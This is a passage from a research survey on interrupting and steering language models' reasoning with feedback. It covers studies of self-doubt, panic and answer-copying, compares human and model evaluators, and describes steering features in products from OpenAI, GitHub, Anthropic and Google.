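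Pausing Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the end of a paragraph gave the same trends as pausing it at an arbitrary character. The pause point mattered much more in the Think-with-Me trial, perhaps because that solver had trained with pauses at transition words, while Qwen3-8B had no training on interruptions.

### Inside the reasoning or as a user message

A program can also end the reasoning at the cut and send the update as a new user message. Without the note, this worked better than inserting the update into the reasoning, but with the note it worked slightly worse. Chen and colleagues found that models reject a planted claim more readily when it is labeled as coming from outside, so the user role and the note plausibly both help by making clear who is speaking.

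Part of the difference is technical. Qwen3 supports only one block of reasoning per reply and often failed to produce the right format after a user message. Wu and colleagues accepted correct answers in any format, but its performance remained fairly low. A model built to resume reasoning after a message might do better.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues also compared putting feedback on finished answers in a single long prompt with presenting it in a conversation, and found only marginal differences. But their conversation showed the solver's attempts as user messages and the feedback as assistant replies, the reverse of ordinary use. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about feedback that arrives as a user message.

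### Hints and changed problems

Combining the two studies into a single estimate of uptake would be a mistake, because they supply very different information. A hint such as "check the division in step 3" agrees with the question, and the model can confirm it by dividing again. An update that changes the problem requires the model to decide which of two conflicting statements to believe. Self-doubt may therefore be less common with hints. But an update states exactly what has changed, while a model given a hint may still have to work out how to repair its reasoning.

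The studies also differ in how many chances the model had to use feedback. The solvers in *FEEDBACK FRICTION* had up to ten rounds of feedback, each after a complete attempt. The models in the interruption study received one update and gave one answer. Neither study gave the model a checkable hint partway through its reasoning, as Think-with-Me does. The closest experiment is in *FoE*. As in the interruption study, a later message had less effect.

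### Telling a model to stop or hurry

An evaluator may want to end the reasoning instead of correcting it. Wu and colleagues tested this in two ways. One was a hard interruption, in which the program closes the reasoning block so that the model has to answer. Later interruptions generally led to higher accuracy, as one would expect if the reasoning was making progress.

However, the models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which the researchers call reasoning leakage. When interrupted early on hard problems, they wrote answers up to ten times the normal length. In programming tasks, they wrote their reasoning in code comments. Making them give math answers in the final format right away shortened the replies but lowered accuracy, so the leaked reasoning was useful, much like the written-out answers in Vitenko's test.

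In one example, Qwen3-1.7B had to find the age of someone three times as old as a person who is twice as old as a four-year-old. When its reasoning was interrupted early, it answered 12, then worked through the problem step by step in an explanation and reached the correct answer, 24. A program that reads only the first answer would mark this wrong, and one that counts only the tokens in the reasoning block would miss most of the work. Token savings from early stopping are therefore meaningful only if the count includes the answer and its explanation.

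In a soft interruption, researchers insert a request for an answer as soon as possible but leave the model's reasoning open. Models handled easy problems well. On harder ones, some stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer. The researchers call this failure panic, and they counted cases where the model closed its reasoning after using less than 1% of the space it had left. Accuracy fell by up to 30%.

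Panic was most common when the request came early in the trace. On the AIME problems, gpt-oss-20B had a panic rate of 30.5% when the request came 30% of the way through, but only 4.6% when it came at 90%. The larger gpt-oss-120B had a higher panic rate than gpt-oss-20B, at 52.8% compared with 30.7%.

One of these traces involves a lottery with 210 possible draws, 115 of which win a prize and one of which wins the grand prize. The task is to find the chance of the grand prize given that the player has won something, which is 1/115. The model had already found the 115 winning draws when the request to hurry arrived. It then divided 1/210 by 115/210 and wrote 1/105, a slip it might have caught with a little more time.

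Think-with-Me uses both kinds of stop. If its evaluator signals a stop too early, this resembles a soft interruption, and the solver may answer before it has finished checking. The two cases are only loosely comparable, because Think-with-Me trains its solver on these signals and none of the models in the interruption study had such training.

Wu and colleagues could not run the full test on commercial models because providers do not let outsiders edit unfinished reasoning. They instead switched off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and had it write visible reasoning and an answer in its reply, which they could interrupt. Leakage, panic and self-doubt all appeared, and the note again only partly helped with self-doubt. The model performs well below its normal ability in this mode, so the test shows that the failures are not limited to open models but does not measure how often they occur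 in the model's native reasoning.

### Reasoning about feedback or copying it

When a model changes its answer after a comment, it may have understood the comment or just copied an answer from it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) tested what models do with finished reasoning that contradicts its own conclusion. In the bakery problem, such reasoning would have four correct steps that lead to 19, followed by the line "The answer is 21."

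Garcia varied the steps and the last line separately. The table gives the share of correct answers on school arithmetic:

| Steps shown | Last line shown | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

The last line mattered far more than the steps. The smaller model could still use the steps, though. In a related test, it answered 58% of problems correctly from the steps alone and only 6% from the question alone. The source of the steps made little difference. Qwen2.5-3B followed a wrong last line in 69% of cases when reading its own reasoning, compared with 63% when reading reasoning from the dataset.

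The position of the wrong answer also mattered. Qwen2.5-7B followed it 59% of the time when it came at the end, but only 2% of the time when it came in a header before the question. An inserted comment is also at the end of the context when the model resumes, which is where models are most likely to copy an answer.

The effect shrank in larger models. In the Qwen2.5 family, the rate of following the wrong answer fell from 59% at 7 billion parameters to 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. Size is not the only factor, because two other 14-billion-parameter models followed the wrong answer more often, Phi-4 30% of the time and Qwen3-14B 48%. Garcia did not test any leading commercial model, and the results at 32 billion parameters give little reason to expect a strong effect in those models.

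The finding is relevant to Think-with-Me because its solver starts from a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, apparently the same model that followed the wrong last line 98% of the time in Garcia's test. If an evaluator's comment names a wrong answer, the solver may well adopt it. But the models in Garcia's test read a finished solution and gave an answer, apparently with little reasoning of their own, while Think-with-Me's solver can keep reasoning after each comment.

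It can be hard to tell whether a model understands feedback or just copies the answer from it, as a study of social bias shows. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) asked small models questions that invite a stereotype but lack the information needed to answer, so "unknown" is always correct. On questions about age, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 87.0% after prompts to avoid bias, and to 98.8% after feedback from another model. The researchers then replaced that feedback with either a short statement giving only the answer, "unknown", or a short explanation of why the alternatives were biased. Both brought accuracy to about 100%.

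Accuracy can't show whether the model followed the explanation, because telling it the answer worked just as well. Liu and colleagues argue from the models' internal activations that the models did not use feedback effectively, despite their accuracy. In another test, models made their own text less toxic. When asked to pick the less toxic of two of their versions, they were right less often than their success at rewriting would suggest, so a model can evidently produce a better answer without being able to recognize it as better.

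An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving a model both correct and incorrect comments, on both right and wrong reasoning. A model that copies would follow all of the comments, while one that reasons would accept more of the correct ones. *FEEDBACK FRICTION* masks the answer, which prevents the simplest kind of copying but does not test whether the model can reject bad advice.

### Training for uptake

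On AIME24, Think-with-Me's comments helped only a trained solver. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) found that leading models struggled to use feedback on complex reasoning tasks, and it treats using feedback as a skill that training can improve. Its method turns ordinary problems into conversations between a student model and a teacher that has information the student lacks. The student tries the problem over several turns. When a program finds the student's answer correct, the student earns a reward of 1 and the conversation ends.

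Like the reward in Think-with-Me, this reward lets the student ignore unhelpful comments. But if the teacher is nearly always right in training, the student has little incentive to learn when to ignore its comments, and may rely too much on a less reliable evaluator.

Feedback can also reveal too much during training. *LANPO* (2025), which combines written feedback with numerical rewards, reports that feedback containing the correct solution raised training accuracy but made the model generalize worse, because it encouraged the model to memorize the leaked answers. A teacher therefore has to give enough help for the student to improve without giving away the solution.

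Wu and colleagues propose, but have not tried, training models to handle interruptions using simulated updates and requests to hurry, with rewards for correct answers and penalties for leakage, panic and self-doubt. If every update in training were genuine, the penalty for self-doubt could teach the model to accept whatever appeared between the tags. Including some false updates and rewarding the model for rejecting them would make the training harder but closer to real use.

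## Comparisons of people and models as the source of feedback

In the Think-with-Me trial, graduate students and a larger model both served as evaluators, and the solver's scores were too similar to rank the two kinds of evaluator. Even when scores are similar, a person and a model may interrupt at different moments, reveal different amounts of the solution and overlook different errors. The person may also know things about the task that no model could work out.

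### When models interrupt

*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) introduced INT-BENCH, a test in which a teacher watches a student model reason and may interrupt it once. The student, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model told to reason step by step, first solves the whole problem alone. A program then shows its reasoning to the teacher 50 characters at a time, and after each piece the teacher either waits or writes a message. If the teacher writes one, the program discards the rest of the reasoning, adds the message and lets the student continue.

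In a second condition, the teacher sees the complete reasoning, the student's answer and whether it was right before deciding whether and where to interrupt. The teacher has a reference solution in both conditions, so all of this is oracle feedback. There were 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers, and the student alone got 43% right. Four models took turns as teacher, with these average results:

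| | Teacher watches the reasoning unfold | Teacher knows the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Problems interrupted | 90% | 54% |
| Average point of interruption | 18% of the way through | 56% of the way through |
| Right answers made wrong, as a share of interruptions | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| Net gain per interruption | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The net gain is the share of interruptions that made a wrong answer right, minus the share that made a right answer wrong. The two columns cover different problems, so the higher net gain for teachers who knew the outcome may not mean that they write better messages. Those teachers interrupted fewer than 3% of the students who would have been right, so they had few right answers to make wrong and many wrong answers to fix.

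The rates Teo and colleagues give for each model and subject allow a rough correction. In the first condition, where teachers did not know the outcome, about 38% of the interrupted students were on their way to a right answer. This gives a fix rate of about 41%, compared with about a third when teachers knew the outcome. Averaged over all problems, including those without an interruption, the net gain was about 18 points in the first condition and 16 in the second. So knowing the outcome mainly helped teachers decide which students to leave alone. The comparison is approximate because brain teasers make up more of the interruptions in the second condition. The researchers also dropped about 23% of the messages in that condition, mostly because a program could not find the place the teacher had chosen.

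Some models hardly reacted to the student's reasoning. In code debugging, GPT-5.2 interrupted after an average of 52 characters, so it nearly always interrupted after the first piece. In the bakery problem, the first 50 characters would end partway through step 2, before the student had made any mistake. When the pieces were 300 characters long, GPT-5.2 interrupted after 302. Telling it to intervene only if truly necessary made no difference, and neither did replacing the student with a second copy of GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Flash was more selective. In mathematics, it interrupted 37% of all students but only 13% of those who would have been right.

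Think-with-Me limits this tendency by fixing the pause points and letting the evaluator tell the solver to continue. Anyone building a system that leaves the timing to the evaluator would have to test each model for the tendency.

### People waited longer

For a comparison with people, Teo and colleagues chose 30 brain teasers that need little specialist knowledge. They recruited 50 participants online, 25 for each condition, and each participant taught the student on six teasers. The participants also had the solutions.

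| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the reasoning unfold: problems interrupted | 74% | 94% |
| Average point of interruption | 74% of the way through | 24% of the way through |
| Knowing more in advance: problems interrupted | 79% | 71% |
| Average point of interruption | 63% of the way through | 57% of the way through |

People behaved much the same whether or not they were given the outcome, but the models interrupted far less when they had it. On the six teasers the student would have solved without help, the models' interruption rate fell from 72% to zero, while people's stayed at around 40%. A third of people's messages in those cases praised or confirmed the student's answer. Others pointed out a faulty step on the way to a right answer, which is useful to anyone relying on the reasoning as well as the answer.

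Waiting gives an evaluator more evidence, but it also leaves more faulty text in the student's context, and in *FoE* models used an error signal much less when it came late. People may have held back partly because they were reluctant to type. Teo and colleagues do not report how the student performed after receiving people's messages, so their study cannot show whether this restraint led to better answers.

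### Hints and solutions

The models' messages also revealed more of the solution than people's did. The researchers had GPT-5.2 sort the messages on the 30 teasers by how much of the solution they contained. About 90% of the models' messages revealed the full solution, nearly all of it or the key idea. For people, the share was 62% when they watched the reasoning unfold and 40% when they had read all of it first.

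In one teaser, the word BEETROOT changes letter by letter into YOURSELF, and the solution is "be true to yourself". When the student had only begun to describe the list of words, GPT-5.2 interrupted to say that the first word sounds like "be true to". A participant on the same teaser suggested saying the phrase out loud. On another teaser, the student claimed that a letter was missing from a word, and a participant wrote, "Brink contains an i. Try again".

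To find out how much reasoning the student still had to do after receiving a message, Teo and colleagues also made it answer immediately after the interruption. In mathematics, this reduced the gain, so the student must have needed to reason from the message. In code debugging, the net gain rose from 0.17 to 0.24, and on brain teasers it fell only from 0.30 to 0.27, probably because many of these messages already contained most of the answer. An evaluator without a reference solution can't give that kind of help, so the gains in INT-BENCH are probably higher than a model proxy would achieve in ordinary use.

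The help did not carry over to new problems either. The student tried 300 new problems that required the same skills as earlier ones, with the earlier problem, the teacher's message and its own revised reasoning in its context. Compared with starting afresh, its accuracy changed by −2 points in mathematics, −4 in code and +4 on brain teasers, none of them significant. This matters more for human learners than for a model that only needs to get one problem right. But if a correction doesn't carry over, the evaluator has to repeat it each time the model makes the same mistake, which is a larger burden for a person than for another model.

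### Errors that both models miss

An evaluator without the solution can correct only the errors it notices. The experiments in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* suggest that models tend to overlook the same errors when they judge as when they revise.

In those experiments, a larger and a smaller model both fixed more flaws with feedback. People wrote the feedback in real conversations, but for planted flaws, the model that had inserted the flaw also wrote the "user's" comment. These comments helped the larger model most when they explained the fix, raising the share of flaws it fixed by 9 percentage points. Naming only the problem added about 6 points, and saying only that something was wrong added about 3.

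A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared each revision made with feedback to one made without it. This time the judge did not see the feedback. The table covers only cases where the revision made with feedback had fixed the flaw and the other had not, so a perfect judge would score 100%:

| | Judge preferred the fixed version: planted flaws | Judge preferred the fixed version: real conversations |
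|---|---|---|
| Revisions by the larger model | 54.6% | 34% |
| Revisions by the smaller model | 80.9% | 54% |

The same judge model also decided which revisions fixed the flaw, but for that task it had the feedback to check against. So a model can often confirm that a flaw is gone once someone has named it, yet fail to notice the flaw by itself. The figures for real conversations are less reliable, because there the judge agreed only weakly with human annotators about what was fixed.

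The paper's explanation is that a model judges poorly on questions where it could not have fixed the answer itself. In a test of this explanation, Gemini 3 Flash, the larger of the two revising models, judged pairs of revisions by the smaller one. It failed to pick the fixed version in 12.3% of cases where it could fix the flaw without help and in 27.8% of those where it had needed feedback.

That difference could also arise because some flaws are hard for any reader to see. The judge's preference for polished answers also contributes. When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in the planted flaw, it preferred the original at least 96.6% of the time. It seems to have missed the flaw mainly when the two versions also differed in style and layout. The study has no human baseline for these comparisons because the annotators found it too hard to track small details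 through such long answers.

A model proxy's approval is therefore least reliable on the errors where the solver most needs help. If the solver and the proxy both misread the bakery question and forget the 5 rolls each café already has, the proxy will judge the reasoning sound and tell the solver to stop. A more capable proxy should share fewer errors with the solver, but a slightly more capable one may not be enough. On planted flaws, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged Gemini 3 Flash's revisions no better (54.6%) than Flash itself did (54.4%). The gap was larger with Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, which picked the fixed version among its own revisions in 67.6% of cases, compared with 80.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same pairs.

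Think-with-Me's solver and its usual evaluator both derive from the Qwen2.5 family, so they may share blind spots. The solver did better with Kimi K2 as evaluator, but Kimi K2 is also a stronger model. Measuring the effect of shared blind spots would require two equally capable evaluators, only one of them related to the solver.

### Letting people edit the reasoning

A person who finds an error can also rewrite the faulty step and have the model solve the problem again, as in Deep Interaction, a method from Zhou and colleagues. They tested it on 20,000 science and mathematics questions, ranging from university-entrance to university level. The model answered 54.2% of them correctly without help.

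| | Right after one correction | Right after four | Wrong answers fixed by the first correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing out errors in conversation | 65.2% | 80.4% | 24% |
| Editing the reasoning | 74.9% | 86.7% | 45% |
| Editing by an expert | 82.4% | 92.4% | 62% |

The last column follows from the others because only wrong answers went back for correction, so no right answer could become wrong. The expert could also do some of the calculations by hand, so part of that row's advantage comes from the expert's own work.

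QAgent, a program that imitates a human corrector, made most of the corrections in these tests. It uses a model that has the reference solution. Zhou and colleagues compared it with university students on 200 hard problems that the solver had failed. After four rounds, the solver had reached the right answer on 172 problems with the students' help and on 150 with QAgent's. QAgent's running totals over the four rounds were 0, 50, 100 and 150. Such regular totals suggest that the researchers picked the problems according to how QAgent had done on them, so the comparison can't show which corrector is better.

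One of their printed examples shows what can go wrong when an evaluator works backwards from a known answer. The solver had to compare two batteries using a graph of voltage against current, and it mistook which line was steeper. The model giving feedback left this misreading uncorrected and wrote that a steeper line means a smaller internal resistance, when it means a larger one. The solver accepted this false rule and reached the right option. With human guidance, the solver read the graph correctly and reached the same option by sound reasoning. A score based only on the final answer would rate the two runs equally.

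People can also mislead a solver. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model may follow a wrong edit and then justify the result. Their system also has a second model condense the edited reasoning before the solver reads it, which can distort what the person meant. In a check of 617 edits, the condensed version kept the person's meaning 87.2% of the time. The solver made the intended correction in 89.0% of those cases, compared with 69.6% of the cases where the meaning was distorted.

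In a small user study, editing took less time per correction than conversation (14.2 versus 19.7), and users were more satisfied with editing. The paper doesn't report the unit of time or the number of participants.

In *Vis-CoT*, Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues (2025) turned the model's reasoning into a diagram in which users could delete steps or add their own. In one example, a model counting the legs of a farmer's animals added two for the farmer, and the user deleted that step. With such edits, Llama-2-70B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.8% to 91.7%. These figures deserve little weight. The participants could presumably do school arithmetic themselves, and the study doesn't report how they would have scored without the model. It also claims to have used all 1,319 test problems, which would have taken more than 100 hours at the average time it gives per task, with only 24 participants.

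### What people know about their own problem

The comparisons so far use problems with a known answer, where a person's only possible advantage over a model is skill. But many real requests depend on what the user wants. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* used a model to filter feedback from real conversations, discarding any that would not apply to other users with the same question, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. This removed just over half of the feedback. The filter makes sense for measuring whether feedback corrects objective errors, but it excludes the comments that a model standing in for the user is least able to replace.

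*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a tool that collects this kind of information before the model answers. Hippo arranges DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as a tree of topics that the user can edit. A second model, GPT-4o, flags points that depend on the user's circumstances or preferences, and Hippo stops there to ask the user. An early version stopped at every point, which demanded too much of the user's attention.

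Sixteen people used Hippo and a plain text version of the reasoning, which they could also edit, to work on personal dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food. On average, they rated their control over the reasoning 5.8 out of 7 with Hippo, compared with 4.2 with plain text, and their awareness of the model's assumptions 6.3, compared with 4.7. Their satisfaction with the final response was 6.1 with Hippo and 5.5 with plain text, a difference that could be due to chance. The dilemmas have no correct answer, so the study measured how people felt about the tool, not whether it improved the model's reasoning.

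People seldom edited anything unless the tool asked them to. With the plain text, only four of the 16 added their own experiences or opinions. When Hippo asked, participants supplied facts the model could not have known. One wrote that their friends tended to gaslight people, and the final response included advice on what to say if that happened. People would accept only so many questions, though, and another participant felt that a model that needed so much confirmation was "not that good".

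### The work of reading a trace

People also have to find the place that needs correcting. Eleven of Hippo's 16 participants rarely or never looked at a model's reasoning in everyday use. In *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), nine experienced users tried to find the errors in a reasoning trace. Several complained that it was too long and had no summary. When the model went back and corrected itself, four users could not trace its conclusions to their premises. Some had to search the web to check claims.

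The researchers then built a tool that checks factual claims against web sources and logical steps with a formal solver. The tool flags a claim as an error if the sources conflict or if it finds none. It therefore misses fewer errors but gives the user more false alarms to sort through. In interviews, 16 users said it helped them locate errors and their causes.

The layout of the reasoning alone makes some difference. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Nguyen, 2025) compared ordinary text with three interactive formats in a study of 125 people. Participants performed significantly better with the interactive formats. The fastest format was a graph, which took them 57.9 seconds on average, compared with 64.7 for ordinary text. Saving about 10% of the time would not make it practical to read tens of thousands of tokens at every pause.

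Better layout also can't give people expertise they lack. Teo and colleagues limited their human study to brain teasers because mathematics and code would have required specialists. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, one of the two annotators specialized in code and mathematics, but they still marked 16 of 110 technical samples as too unfamiliar to judge. As models take on harder problems, fewer people will be able to check their steps, and those people's time will cost more.

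This favours having a capable model or a formal checker review the steps, and stopping for a person only when the next step depends on what that person knows or wants. In the bakery problem, a calculator can check the division, but only the owner can say whether the question should have been about deliveries. Hippo already works partly this way. Its weakness is that a model generates the questions, so an assumption the model fails to flag never reaches the person. A neuroscientist who later tried Hippo on a research question found that it did not always stop where they wanted to step in.

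## Steering in released products

Hippo stops and asks the user for input, but most released products let the user send a message at any point while the model keeps working. Companies call this steering. By December 2026, OpenAI, GitHub, Anthropic and Google all offered some form of it.

### Steering in ChatGPT

OpenAI added steering to ChatGPT on 5 November 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), users can click "update" during a long query and send new information without restarting or losing progress. OpenAI intended the feature for slow tasks, such as questions to GPT-5 Pro or deep research, a mode that searches the web at length and writes a report. In OpenAI's example, someone looking for a bookshelf remembers partway through that their wall is 72 inches wide and they can't drill into it.

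Later versions gave users more to react to. Since February 2026, users have been able to edit the plan for a deep research report before work begins and redirect the research while it runs. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released in March 2026, outlines its approach at the start of longer tasks, and users can add instructions while it works. Since October 2026, GPT-6 has been able to show users part of its answer while it is still reasoning.

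OpenAI does not explain in these announcements how the user's text reaches the model. The program could insert the text into the unfinished reasoning, as Think-with-Me does. It could also hold the text until the model finishes a stretch of work, or restart the model with a longer prompt. All three could look much the same to the user.

### Inside the reasoning or at the next boundary

Many products that offer steering run the model as an agent that carries out a task by using tools, such as searching files or running commands. The program calls the model, which reasons and then outputs either a tool call or its final answer. After a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. A turn usually means everything from the user's request to the final answer, so one turn can contain many model calls.

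If a program inserts a comment f after reasoning token r_k, the model continues from

x, r_1, …, r_k, f

When a program delivers the message at a boundary, it lets the current call finish. The model completes its reasoning r and asks for a tool, and the tool returns a result o. The program then adds f as a new message from the user, and the next call starts from

x, r, o, f

(Some systems may drop part of r between calls.) OpenClaw's *Steering queue* describes this kind of delivery, in which steering never interrupts a running tool.

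Suppose the bakery's owner realizes during step 2 that they wanted to know how many rolls to deliver to each café, not how many each café would end up with. If the model uses a calculator for every step, the owner's message can reach it before step 3, and the model can stop at 14. If the model works through all four steps in a single call, the message can't reach it until it has answered 19. A program that inserts text inside the reasoning could add the message after step 2 in both cases.

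Boundary delivery therefore works best for agents that use tools often, and offers little control over long reasoning without tool calls. Its advantages are that the message is labeled as the user's and the model does not have to resume mid-thought. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, models used an update better when it came as a new user message than when it appeared without explanation inside their reasoning. Those experiments are only loosely comparable to boundary delivery, because they cut the reasoning short instead of waiting for it to end.

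### Mid-turn steering in OpenAI's API

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) dates steering in the API, the service that developers use to build on OpenAI's models, to 3 September 2026. It works only with the GPT-6 family. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering*, a guide for developers, gives an example in which a user asks for a project plan and then, while the model is writing, asks for a project small enough for one developer to finish in two weeks. The process has these steps:

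1. The developer's program sends the message over a connection that stays open while the model works.
2. The API confirms that it has queued the message, which does not mean that the model has acted on it.
3. The server finishes the current "output item" and any tool already running on OpenAI's servers.
4. The API starts a new response that includes the message. If the model needs an approval or the result of a tool that the developer runs, the message waits for that too.

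The model receives the message at a boundary between output items. OpenAI does not specify in the guide whether a stretch of reasoning counts as an output item. If it does, the model may write thousands more tokens before it receives the message.

According to OpenAI, steering does not rewrite output that the API has already sent to the developer's application, undo earlier actions or cancel tools that have already started. Suppose an agent is emailing the nine cafés to tell them how many rolls to expect, and the owner notices after five emails that the number is wrong. A steering message can correct the remaining emails, but not the five already sent, or a sixth if the email tool has already started sending it. To prevent the first wrong email, the owner would have to require approval before the agent sends anything.

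In a separate guide, OpenAI describes the new response as a continuation that preserves completed work. The model avoids repeating sound work, but its earlier mistakes presumably stay in the context, where it can build on them. The research system interwhen instead deletes the faulty text. Steering can also raise costs, because token limits apply separately to the original response and the continuation.

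### Steering and queueing in coding tools

GitHub distinguishes steering from queueing in the Copilot SDK, a toolkit for building coding agents into other software. A steering message enters the conversation before the next model call in the current turn, while a queued message waits for that turn to end and then starts its own. GitHub recommends steering when the agent is doing the wrong thing, and queueing for follow-up work, such as fixing the tests afterwards.

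GitHub describes steering as best-effort. If the model has already committed to a tool call, the message waits for that call to finish. If the turn ends first, the program moves the message to the queue, so the model receives the feedback after the work instead of during it.

Companies disagree about which mode should be the default. The Copilot SDK queues messages by default because steering can disrupt work in progress. Replit's coding agent steers by default, as does the one described in Kiro's *Queue steering*. Amp's *Steer, Don't Queue* announced a switch from queueing to steering so the agent would act on feedback sooner. It advises users who find this too abrupt to begin a message with "When done, then". GitHub's page on Copilot's command-line tool now describes every message sent during a task as steering, though an earlier version also listed queueing as an option.

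Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can send messages while the model is working. According to Anthropic, if the model is running tools, the program passes the message on when those tools finish, within the same turn. Otherwise the message waits until the turn ends. Users can also press a key to send it immediately, in which case the program moves running work to the background if it can and interrupts the turn if it can't.

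Anthropic also runs agents for developers on its own servers. According to Anthropic's *Session event stream*, an interrupt stops an agent's response immediately, though it can take longer to apply while tools are running. The model then starts a new turn with the user's next message. The message can reach the model sooner than if it waited for a boundary, but the model does not resume the interrupted response.

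Google offers steering in Gemini CLI, its command-line agent, as an experimental feature that is off by default. Google's *Model steering (experimental)* explains that the program adds an instruction to the user's hint, telling the model to re-evaluate its plan and change only the affected tasks. A separate small model writes a one-sentence acknowledgement for the user. The acknowledgement confirms that the program received the hint but can't show that the main model understood it.

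Google's Gemini app has a simpler control. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds "Answer Now" Button To Gemini App* (2026) describes a button that stops the reasoning and has a faster model answer right away. The button adds no feedback. It resembles Wu and colleagues' hard interruption, except that a different model gives the answer.

The table compares what the companies specify:

| Product | When the message reaches the model | What the company leaves open |
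|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Not stated | How the text enters the context |
| OpenAI's API | In a new response, after the current output item and running hosted tools finish | Whether a stretch of reasoning is an output item |
| Copilot SDK | Before the next model call in the turn | Whether the model still sees its earlier reasoning |
| Claude Code | When running tools finish, or after the turn | Whether the model still sees its earlier reasoning |
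| Anthropic's hosted agents | At the start of a new turn, after an interrupt | How much of the interrupted response the model keeps |
| Gemini CLI | At the start of the agent's next turn | Whether a "turn" is one model call or the whole task |
| Replit's agent | During the current turn | The exact point |

None of these companies documents inserting a message into unfinished reasoning. ChatGPT might do so, but OpenAI has not described its method.

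### How steering differs from the research methods

Unlike Think-with-Me, the products have no evaluator that reads the trace at fixed pause points. This avoids the computation of repeated reading, but an error goes uncorrected unless the user is watching and notices it. The model also keeps working while the user types, so even a quick correction may arrive after the model has built further steps on the error.

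Users can correct only what they can see. Gemini CLI shows a summary of the reasoning, according to AI Agent Index's *Gemini CLI*, and GPT-5.4 Thinking starts with a plan. For the bakery problem, a plan might be to subtract the counter sales, divide the rest among the cafés and add the 5 rolls each café already has. The owner could see that the last step isn't wanted, but not that the model later divided 126 by 9 and got 16 instead of 14.

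Steering therefore seems better suited to correcting the goal than the model's calculations. Most of the companies' own examples correct the goal by adding a wall's width, a deadline or the location of a file.

Claude Code has a feature called "You should know", off by default, that comes closer to an evaluator. From time to time during a longer task, a second copy of the model rereads the conversation and looks for something the user may have missed, such as a result that may be wrong. If it finds something, the program shows the user a short note, which reaches the main model only if the user forwards it. The user can therefore block a mistaken note, but only if they recognize the mistake. The second copy may also miss the same things as the main model. Each check adds several thousand tokens of instructions to the bill.

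OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, can also ask for information. According to OpenAI, with GPT-6 Astra it can ask the user a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes reasonable assumptions, but it waits for an answer before making consequential decisions. This could spare users some of the stops that one of Hippo's participants found tiresome, as long as the model correctly judges which decisions are consequential.

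### Reported problems and missing measurements

OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier models sometimes treated a steering message as a new goal and lost track of the original request. This is the reverse of the self-doubt that Wu and colleagues observed, perhaps because a steering message is labelled as the user's latest request. OpenAI claims that Astra is better at keeping track of both the message and the original request. GitHub warns that several steering messages in quick succession can lower the quality of the work, and suggests starting over when the change is large.

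The companies' pages are good evidence that these features exist, of how they are designed to work and of what limits the companies admit, but not that steering makes answers more accurate. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4 listed scores for office work, coding and web browsing, but none for changing direction mid-response. The steering guides from OpenAI, GitHub, Anthropic and Google contain no figures on how often people steer or how often steering improves the result.

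Usage figures alone would not show whether steering helps. People are more likely to intervene when a task is going badly, so steered tasks could end worse on average even if steering helped. A fairer test would randomly deliver users' mid-task messages either at the next boundary or after the turn ends, then compare final results and total cost. GitHub's two modes already provide both kinds of delivery.
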